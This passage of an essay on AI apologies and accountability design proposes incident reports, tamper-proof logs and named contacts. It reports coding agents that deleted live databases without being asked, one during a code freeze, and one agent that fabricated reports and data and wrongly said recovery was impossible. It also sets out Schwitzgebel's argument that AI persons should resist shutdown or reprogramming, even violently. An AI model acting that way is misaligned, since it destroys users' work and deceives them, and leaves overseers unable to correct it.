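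Developers can resolve some of the uncertainty by testing, but testing can't settle the dispute between Véliz and Semler over whether moral agents must be able to feel. On that question, the designer can only present the facts that both would accept. If a system weighs other people's interests but shows no sign of feeling, its design should reflect both facts, and users can then decide which matters. Leaving out sighs and smiles may not be enough to keep the question open, because users fill in what the design leaves out. Pauketat and colleagues' participants tended to see an autonomous AI as more sentient too.

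Schwitzgebel and Sebo also consider adjusting a system to how particular people or groups perceive AI. They note that this would be more precise but could feel invasive. Adjusting for blame would have another drawback, because a company would learn which customers are quickest to forgive a machine.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) argues that an AI that might be a person, but might fall far short of one, puts us in a catastrophic moral dilemma. Schwitzgebel would prefer to prevent this uncertainty from arising. Uncertainty about responsibility alone is less alarming because we already live with it. Teenagers spend years being partly responsible for what they do, and their parents manage imperfectly by holding them more responsible in some matters than in others.

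### When one mistake is worse than the other

A designer who isn't sure how responsible a system is can make two mistakes. She can make a mere program seem responsible, which may lead customers to excuse the company. Or she can make a responsible agent seem like a mere program, which denies it the standing of an agent that can explain itself, make amends and earn thanks.

For now, excusing the company is the more pressing danger. Apologetic chatbots already exist, whereas Semler and Antill defend only the possibility of responsible machines. A customer who forgives a chatbot may also miss the deadline for a claim against the company, while an agent wrongly exempted from blame could still give its side later if it still existed. Wrongly exempting agents could become the more pressing danger, because people who think a being can't answer for itself are unlikely to take its requests seriously.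 Alexander and Simon warn that if future AI persons went unrecognised, the gap between their legal status and the status they thought they should have could lead to conflict.

Designers might therefore play safe and make every system look less responsible than it might be. Schwitzgebel and Sebo distinguish two reasons for doing so. The first is that if users tend to overestimate a system, making it look slightly less responsible than it is can leave them with accurate reactions. This is relatively easy to justify. The second is that overestimating the system would be more harmful than underestimating it, so a designer might understate its responsibility even if users then react inaccurately. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say that this is arguably a kind of deception, and they leave open whether it is ever warranted in ordinary circumstances.

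There is some evidence that people tend to blame machines too much. Nguyen and colleagues report their own experiment with mock jurors and cite another based on well-known AI failures. When the stories in the latter described a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another study they cite, participants blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a fairly similar degree. But Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI less than a human for the same decision. A designer who removes friendly features to reduce excessive blame could also increase it, since a formal chatbot sometimes seemed to have more agency than a warm one in Zhang and Zhao's experiment.

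Deliberately inducing a false attitude is harder to defend for blame than for sympathy. Suppose a future agent understood that it had wronged a customer, and its developer hid this so that she would complain to the company. The passenger at the ship's rail can rescue only one of the two in the water, but this customer can blame both the agent and the company, just as she can blame both a rude waiter and the manager who keeps him on. Her attention is limited, so it matters that the company's part is easy to see, but the developer can make it clear without lying about the agent.

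### Agents that look like tools

So far the matching rule has only limited how much agency a system may signal, so a system that signals nothing would satisfy it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy also sets a minimum, because it requires that people experience a system as mattering if and only if it does. The extended policy needs a minimum too, at least where users would act badly if they underestimated a system's agency. A spam filter needn't announce each of the thousands of choices it makes a day, but a nurse should know whether a program is offering her advice or has already made a decision about her patient.

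People may watch a capable agent too little if it looks like a mere tool. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, visibly broken or defective in hidden ways. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, or saw the evidence and misread it. However, the researchers did not vary whether the agent looked like a tool, so the study can't show that the agent's appearance caused people to miss the defects.

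Interviews with designers and developers suggest that calling something a tool may even encourage people to check it. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), participants who described a language model as a tool typically reviewed its output and kept the final decision. Some designed their interfaces to keep it that way. One software engineer was comfortable with the model's suggestions because "I'm still deciding". For these participants, "tool" described an arrangement in which a person was in charge, so the word becomes misleading if people keep using it after that arrangement changes.

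*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, 2026) found arrangements of this kind in interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some cases, AI was an assistant that supported workers' decisions. In others, it was an arbiter, whose decisions workers had to explain to other people, or a manager that directed their work. Lee describes how workers can be held responsible for outcomes they no longer have the authority to decide. If an arbiter looks like an assistant, a patient who objects to its decision will naturally blame the nurse who reads it out. An accountability cue can therefore be missing as well as misleading. Under the matching rule, a design would show that the system made the decision and who gave it that power, without suggesting that the system meant well or badly.

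Undershooting would also be disrespectful if the system were a person. Suppose an AI person breaks a promise to a customer because keeping it would have exposed somebody else's medical records. It wants to explain, but its interface can only display "Task incomplete. Contact support." The customer probably won't resent it, because she doesn't know that anyone made a choice. But the design isn't kind to the AI, because it also keeps her from reasoning with it, much as we temporarily give up reasoning with a delirious friend when we stop blaming him. The AI can't give her the explanation that might earn her thanks. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, hold that any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect, and an AI with self-respect would presumably mind being treated this way.

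### Changing the system instead

When a system and its signals don't match, a designer could change either one. If a chatbot apologises for mistakes it can't be responsible for, the company could remove the apology or, if it were ever possible, build a chatbot that really felt remorse. The second option would create someone who can be blamed just to make the apology fit. It resembles the perverse fix for Schwitzgebel and Sebo's *Grand Theft Auto* characters, in which the studio makes them really suffer so that players' pity fits.

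Schwitzgebel and Sebo also imagine the reverse mistake in a future version of *Animal Crossing*, a game about village life. The characters are sentient and happy, but they behave so unrealistically that players think they feel nothing. The studio could make the players' belief true by removing the characters' sentience, but that would eliminate a population of happy beings. Suppose the characters also keep their promises and expect their neighbours to do the same, while players, who think the characters are just following a script, cheat them every day. The studio could make betrayal impossible by deleting the characters' understanding of promises, but it should let the characters object instead.

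A company could do something similar without anyone noticing. If it wiped an agent's memory after every complaint, the agent would lose its lasting identity, and its tool-like appearance would become more accurate. The wipes would also remove the wrongdoer and a witness to anything the company had done. Schwitzgebel and Sebo leave open whether an update that removes characters' sentience destroys existing beings or only avoids creating future ones. If it destroys them, whether it also harms or wrongs them may depend on whether they have an interest in surviving.

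So it is usually better to change the system's appearance. But some changes to the system itself are harmless. A developer can give an agent better records, or an owner can put it inside an A-corp, and either change makes the agent easier to hold to account without creating anyone new who could suffer. Making an agent meet all six conditions is a much bigger undertaking.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that no AI with humanlike moral standing should be both safe and aligned. He calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He thinks any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, which a safe and aligned system cannot do. His main example is Klara, the robot narrator of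 Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is devoted to a disabled girl and would gladly die to improve the girl's life even modestly. He thinks it would be an atrocity to build her, however happy she was, because her makers left her unable to value herself as an equal. An apology from Klara would mean little, since she would presumably apologise for anything if it made the girl feel better.

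Schwitzgebel contrasts her with Cam, a custodian at his university's student cafeteria, who enjoys his job and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. An AI with Cam's attitude to work would do the job well but quit if conditions became bad. Schwitzgebel also says that AI persons should be inclined to resist being shut down or reprogrammed, and should be able to revolt violently if people treated them badly enough. He defends both this claim and the emotional alignment policy in *Humanlike*, a draft book (Schwitzgebel, 2026). A company that created a person to handle its complaints would therefore have to let that person resign.

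His argument is about moral standing, which responsibility may not require. If Semler is right, a company might one day build an agent that understands wrongs and answers for them but has no feelings, and perhaps no interests that obedience would sacrifice. Véliz and the strict Strawsonians rule this out because they think a responsible agent must be able to feel. On either view, a responsible agent would have to be able to refuse some orders, because an agent that would carry out any instruction isn't responding to moral reasons.

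People could still keep some means of control over AI persons. Alexander and Simon argue that American law could require an off-switch even for AI persons, as long as it only suspended them and saved their weights and state. They compare this to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict people's liberty under fair procedures. They would also expect an AI person to have a robust inclination to act on moral principles. This is compatible with Schwitzgebel's rejection of alignment, because he objects to building persons whose goals simply match ours, and an agent with moral principles might well refuse its owner. The two proposals do conflict over the off-switch, since Schwitzgebel wants AI persons to be ready to resist it, by harmful means if the situation warrants.

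Schwitzgebel advises anyone who wants a safe and aligned AI to make sure that it isn't a person. A company that follows this advice should change any apologies its chatbot makes.

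## Design choices that keep signals accurate

A company that removes its chatbot's apologies still has to tell customers when something has gone wrong. Real coding agents have produced text very similar to the regretful notes of Max, the imaginary agent. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform where people build programs by describing what they want. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes to the software. According to the San Francisco news site SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible.

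When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a confession that included the phrase "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, also quotes the agent's claims that it "destroyed months of work" and "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score its own bad behaviour, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100.

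According to the blogger Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice and rolling the database back to an earlier state. The Stack, a technology site, found that Replit's own quick-start guide described the rollback feature and specified that it also reverses database changes. The agent's confession was very apologetic, but the agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, which was what he most needed to know.

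### Three messages about one deletion

Suppose the manager's coding agent does much the same thing during a freeze. It could leave her a contrite confession:

> I made a terrible error of judgement. I saw the freeze, I panicked, and I wiped out your customers' records. There is no excuse. I am so sorry, and I promise it will never happen again.

She could instead get an impersonal error notice:

> Something went wrong. Some data may be unavailable. Please try again later.

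Or she could get an incident report:

> At 02:14 the coding agent deleted 41,350 customer records. Nobody had asked it to, and its input included the freeze instruction. Several tests had just failed, and its permissions still allowed deletions. Monday's backup holds all but 150 of the records, and you can restore it here. We have removed the agent's permission to delete live data. Dana Ortiz approved its access, and Sam Lee at the vendor is responsible for the default settings. You can write to either of them here.

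The table sets each message against the conditions of responsibility.

| Condition | Confession | Error notice | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Presents the deletion as the agent's own free choice | Hides that anything acted | The agent acted unasked, within permissions that people gave it |
| Knowledge | Suggests that it understood the freeze | No signal | The instruction was in its input |
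| Response to reasons | "I panicked", which nobody can check | No signal | Gives the order of events and no motive |
| Grasp of moral demands | "There is no excuse" | No signal, which fits | No signal, which fits |
| Good or ill will | "I am so sorry" | No signal, which fits | No signal, which fits |
| Lasting identity | A promise from a run that has ended | No signal | The change is in the settings, which outlast the run |
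| Who should answer | Apparently the agent | Apparently nobody | Two people with names |

The error notice contains little information, so almost none of it is false. It still fails the matching rule, because an agent chose a destructive step and the manager can't tell that from the notice. Critics worry that impersonal wording hides both the machine's part and the company's, and they are right about messages like "Something went wrong," which don't identify who or what acted. The incident report is also impersonal, in that nobody in it expresses a feeling, but each sentence about a decision identifies who or what made it.

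An incident report takes longer to prepare than a confession, because at 02:15 nobody may know why the agent had permission to delete anything. The first version could give only the deletion, the backup and a contact, and say that the cause is still unknown.

### "I deleted it" and "the agent deleted it"

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) mentions a proposal that chatbots should never use first-person pronouns, which would also stop them from producing sentences that look like apologies. The paper does not endorse the proposal, because first-person language may make a chatbot easier to use.

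There isn't much evidence that the pronoun "I" does harm by itself. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which replacing "the system" with "I" did not make a system seem more humanlike overall. The change had only limited effects, sometimes in opposite directions, on how accurate or risky people thought the system was. The verb probably matters more, because people can check "I deleted the records" against a log but can't check "I panicked" that way.

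Still, there is a practical reason to prefer "the coding agent" to "I". The manager will probably forward the message to colleagues, and several agents and people may have had access to the database. If someone pastes the text into an email, readers may not know which of them "I" refers to.

Removing "I" does not by itself make the company's role clear. Freire and colleagues make this point about the language of training. Careful writers sometimes change "the model learned" to "the model was trained", but both phrases can leave out the developers and their choices. Similarly, "Its permissions still allowed deletions" does not identify who approved the permissions, so the incident report goes on to name that person.

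### Motives and remorse

Magnus and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the categorical apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve typical features. The person apologising gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so, names the harms without substituting a small one for a big one, and identifies the moral principles at stake. She shares those principles with the victim, recognises the victim as a moral agent, regrets the act unconditionally, and delivers the apology to the victim directly. She also commits to reform and redress, has sincere intentions, and feels emotions such as sorrow and guilt.

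A bank's recorded apology for keeping you on hold has perhaps two or three of these features. Magnus and colleagues think chatbot apologies are longer but no better. In one of their tests, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and understood how frustrating this could be, although it had only the user's word that there had been an earlier answer.

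Smith treats his list as an ideal, so a chatbot could fall far short of it and still apologise. Magnus and colleagues therefore offer further arguments. An apology, like an umpire's call, takes effect only when someone with the right standing makes it in the right circumstances, and a chatbot lacks that standing. An apology also has to express an attitude that the speaker holds about herself. A chatbot trained on other people's first-person sentences can repeat them, but repeating them doesn't give it beliefs about itself. Finally, an apology repairs a relationship only if the speaker can decide to behave differently. Many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, and better performance later wouldn't show that a chatbot had made such a decision.

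Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have anything like beliefs, as Magnus and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent with good records can carry information from one job to another. Their observation that chatbots apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, justified or not, is harder to answer. A person who did this would be trying to smooth things over. Companies can also test for this behaviour and might one day fix it.

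A defender of chatbots that apologize could reply that users aren't fooled because they are only playing along. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has said something similar about chatbots' factual statements. He thinks we pretend that the chatbot is telling us things, as we pretend that some stars are a hunter called Orion when we want to point out a patch of sky. This pretence is useful because it leads us to something real. Magnus and colleagues answer that pretending a chatbot is sorry teaches us only about an imaginary character, not about the world.

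They allow one exception. A chatbot's remorse would carry information if it apologised more for graver mistakes and didn't apologise when it was right. The Replit agent's remorse was not informative in this way, because the agent rated the disaster 95 out of 100 and Lemkin was able to undo it. A designer who wants to convey severity can give the number of records lost and whether a backup exists, which doesn't require the manager to pretend anything.

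### What people prefer after an error

Customers may want contrition anyway. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that Magnus and colleagues worked on, recruited 195 people online. After 20 were used as a pilot and 13 were excluded for failed attention checks or poor answers, 162 remained. Each participant read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. The chatbot got the time of her reservation wrong, cited a research article that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching though she had said she liked solving problems and working in teams. Alice pointed out the mistake, and participants chose between two apologies at a time.

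A rote apology was just "I'm sorry" and the correction. An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a missed time-zone difference. An empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm to Alice. The correction was the same in all three.

| Error | Order of preference | Which differences were statistically clear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All of them |
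| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both of the others, which were about level |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| All errors together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All of them |

These results mostly favor the incident report. Overall, people preferred an explanation of the cause to sympathy, and about half of those who picked an explanatory apology gave the explanation as a reason. They preferred empathy only when the chatbot had treated Alice unfairly. Across all the stories, the most common reason for choosing an empathic apology was that it acknowledged the effect of the error (26%). An incident report can do this without expressing remorse, for example by warning that customers who call today may find their bookings missing, but it can't satisfy the 25% who liked a sincere and warm style.

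An explanation can also look like an excuse. Of those who rejected an explanatory apology, 12% complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. In the bias story, the chatbot attributed its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought it was avoiding responsibility. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that a good explanatory apology should take clear responsibility. But participants generally didn't think chatbots were responsible for what they do. On average, they rated chatbots' control and responsibility at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. In explaining their ratings, 39% described chatbots as mere programs, 31% pointed to the people who make or use them, and 30% described machines without consciousness.

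If they are right, the company should take responsibility in its own name. Ashktorab and colleagues ask how people would react to an apology that blamed the code, the programmer or the company, but leave this to future research. Their experiment also had no version without "I'm sorry", so we can't tell from it whether users would miss those words. Alice was also always satisfied with whatever she got, and none of her problems was as bad as losing a database.

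Earlier research on robots offers a possible compromise. In a study by Correia and colleagues, a robot that attributed a mistake to a failure in its own speech module kept people's trust better than one that blamed something else. Such a fault report places the cause inside the product without suggesting guilt. But Kim and Song found that humanlike agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, while machinelike agents did better by blaming outside circumstances. A company with a plain, machinelike agent may therefore find that shifting the blame is good for business, and plain wording won't prevent this unless the stated cause is true.

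### Names and other signs of a person

The agent and the company in Lemkin's case were both called Replit. His first post complained that "@Replit" had gone rogue, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded. The shared name was sometimes confusing. When Tom's Hardware writes that Replit gave itself 95 out of 100, a hurried reader might think the company gave itself that score. Still, the shared name let anger at the agent reach the company. If the agent had been called Max, people could more easily have blamed Max without blaming the company.

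In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) propose replacing names like "Claude" and "Pi" with titles like "Language Model Assistant". Bhat held ten conversations with each of six chatbots and found that most of the leading ones had a personified identity, which she and Long think encourages users to see a stable character with its own values and goals. A generic title would remove that impression but make systems harder to tell apart. After a deletion, the manager needs to know which agent did it, which version it was and who started it. The label "Coding agent, run 118, started by Dana Ortiz" gives her all this except the version, and people are unlikely to resent an agent labeled this way.

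Renaming a chatbot from Max to "Assistant" may not help much if it keeps using emotional language such as "I am so sorry," which might be the more important cue to remove. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which expressions of shared feeling made a chatbot seem more humanlike when it was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.

Bhat and Long also object to the animation that makes replies appear gradually, as if somebody were typing. They suggest a setting to turn it off and a line explaining that the system displays its replies slowly to feel more conversational. That line would often be inaccurate, because language models generate text piece by piece and some of the delay is real. Still, an apology that appears a few words at a time could look as if its author is finding it hard to write.

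They also suggest a periodic reminder that reads "I do not have feelings". This suits a coding agent in 2026 fairly well, although it would be too confident for a system whose status experts dispute. The manager also couldn't learn from it whether the system can be held responsible for anything. A message such as "This agent cannot repair the damage. Contact Dana Ortiz" would be more useful to her.

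### Records that the agent does not write

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, running in the Cursor code editor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command to the firm's infrastructure provider, Railway. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that some rental companies could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

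Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints a version of the agent's long confession, in which it stated that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had acted without a request. "I decided to do it on my own", it wrote. Business Today calls this a detailed analysis and remarks that the agent did not hallucinate. But the same article attributes the deletion partly to the agent's misreading of a command to "clean up unused resources". If there was such a command, the agent's claim that nobody had asked it to delete anything is at least incomplete, and the person who wrote the command played a part in the deletion.

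A log would show which instructions an agent received, whether it opened the documentation, and which command it sent, but not whether it "guessed", because that describes a state of mind. So a designer could let an agent summarise what happened, as long as each claim about an action links to the log entry that supports it and the agent leaves out claims about its motives.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log, and software outside its control should write the entries. According to Lemkin, the Replit agent fabricated reports, and an agent that can invent test results can also invent a record of its own good conduct.

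Bhat and Long recommend something similar for ordinary chat, a "trace view" that would show users how the system composed a reply. For example, a note might say that a sentence came from patterns in emotional support forums. Nobody can reliably trace a language model's sentence to its sources, so such notes would often be plausible guesses, and an attempt to correct one false impression would create another. Commands are different because a computer can record each one exactly.

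### Promises

The agent's confession to the manager ends with a promise that it will never happen again, but the run that produced the promise is over, and the next run will have the same permissions and tendencies unless someone changes them. The nearest thing to a binding promise is a setting that prevents the agent from repeating the action, and only people can make sure that setting stays on.

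Magnus and colleagues hope that better chatbots will be able to signal credibly that they will avoid similar errors. That credibility would have to come from outside the chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad's team added guardrails after Lemkin's loss, and a customer can ask Masad whether they are still in place. The incident report's statement that "we have now removed the agent's permission" is credible in the same way, because it describes a completed change that the manager can check.

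Companion apps provide more flagrant examples. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in 2023 and kept a journal. Their companions offered to run a marathon, do yoga and share cookies with them. When one researcher pointed out that the chatbot couldn't do such things, it would not call its offers lies. Another companion excused its mistakes in its "diary" by noting that people get confused and forget things too, which the researcher took as a bid for empathy.

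A promise to remember is a borderline case, because many systems now do store information. Bhat and Long give "I'll remember that you like shorter answers" as an example of language that turns a stored preference into a relationship. "Saved: shorter answers", with a link to change it, makes the same commitment, and the system can keep it. A coding agent could similarly say "Saved: never delete live data", but this would be only modestly better than a vow, since Lemkin's agent also had an instruction not to touch anything. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the Russian security journalist Alexander Antipov (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Antipov's lesson is about the risk of giving an agent unlimited permissions, which no saved instruction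 would have changed.

### A person who can answer

Magnus and colleagues argue that designers themselves benefit when users know who or what is responsible for a chatbot's failures. Current disclosure rules require chatbots to be identified as AI, but don't require users to be told who is responsible for them. As Freire and colleagues describe the rules, New York requires companion chatbots to notify users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and every three hours during continuing use. California requires a notice where a user might otherwise be misled, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to make people aware that they are dealing with an AI.

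Naming a contact is harder when several companies are involved. PocketOS chose to use the agent, Cursor supplied the editor, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway ran the service that carried out the deletion. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, complained that Railway's system had not asked for confirmation. But he also wrote that this "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API", and blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. Crane may be right, but a complaint has to go to someone in particular. Each company could at least name a contact for the part it controls, so that a complaint about the missing confirmation step reaches Railway and one about the agent's guesswork reaches Cursor or Anthropic.

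A named contact could also become a scapegoat. If the incident report names the junior engineer who happened to be on call, people may direct at her the anger that the company has steered away from the agent. The report should name someone with the power to change the decision in question, such as Dana Ortiz, who approved the agent's access and can withdraw it. It should present her as the person to ask without implying that she was at fault, since she may have followed the vendor's advice.

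### Adults who want an expressive agent

Some adults know what a coding agent is and would still enjoy one that grovels, and refusing them seems paternalistic. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's exception for fiction allows some of this, since a user who treats Max's remorse as a performance has no mistaken emotion to correct. Designers could make the performance more obvious. Freire and colleagues report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestion that chatbots should regularly prompt users to adjust the chatbot's personality traits, as players do with characters in role-playing games. A user who has set "remorse" to high herself is less likely to mistake the agent's apologies for real guilt.

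That safeguard has limits. Replika's users already choose their companion's name, looks and personality. Monti and colleagues knew that the software had no intentions, but they still caught themselves wondering whether its replies had some intention behind them, and one of them briefly wondered if it was being sarcastic.

Marchegiani's argument, as set out by Freire and colleagues, offers another answer to the charge of paternalism. She holds that conversational AI is likely to give users false beliefs about its humanlike attributes, and that these beliefs undermine autonomy because people then act on norms that don't apply and do things they didn't really intend. For example, a customer might drop her complaint because the agent seemed so upset. On this argument, accurate signals protect her choices. The argument doesn't cover a user who has no false beliefs and simply likes the grovelling,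 and the case for interfering with that user is weak.

The manager's choice should still affect only the messages she sees. The customers who lost their bookings didn't ask for a remorseful machine, and neither did the colleague who opens an email she forwards. An agent could be as expressive as its user likes in private but use the plain form in any message about a loss that goes to other people. Expressions of regret also shouldn't replace the facts. If the manager wants Max to express regret, that can go below the incident report.

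Companies also don't always respect the choices that the objection relies on. One researcher who tried Replika chose a friendly selfie from her companion and received a blurred romantic one with an invitation to upgrade. If expressive agents sell better, users will find remorse easy to turn on but may have to search for the setting that turns it off. Starting with a plain version and letting users opt in to expressions like remorse would reverse this, with little inconvenience to those who want them.

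Designers can be less strict about apologies for small mistakes. Magnus and colleagues accept that rote apologies may have some value as politeness. If a chatbot displays "Sorry, I misread the recipe" before correcting the quantity of flour, the apology is unlikely to stop anyone from complaining to the company, but a similar apology would be a poor start to a message about 41,350 missing records.
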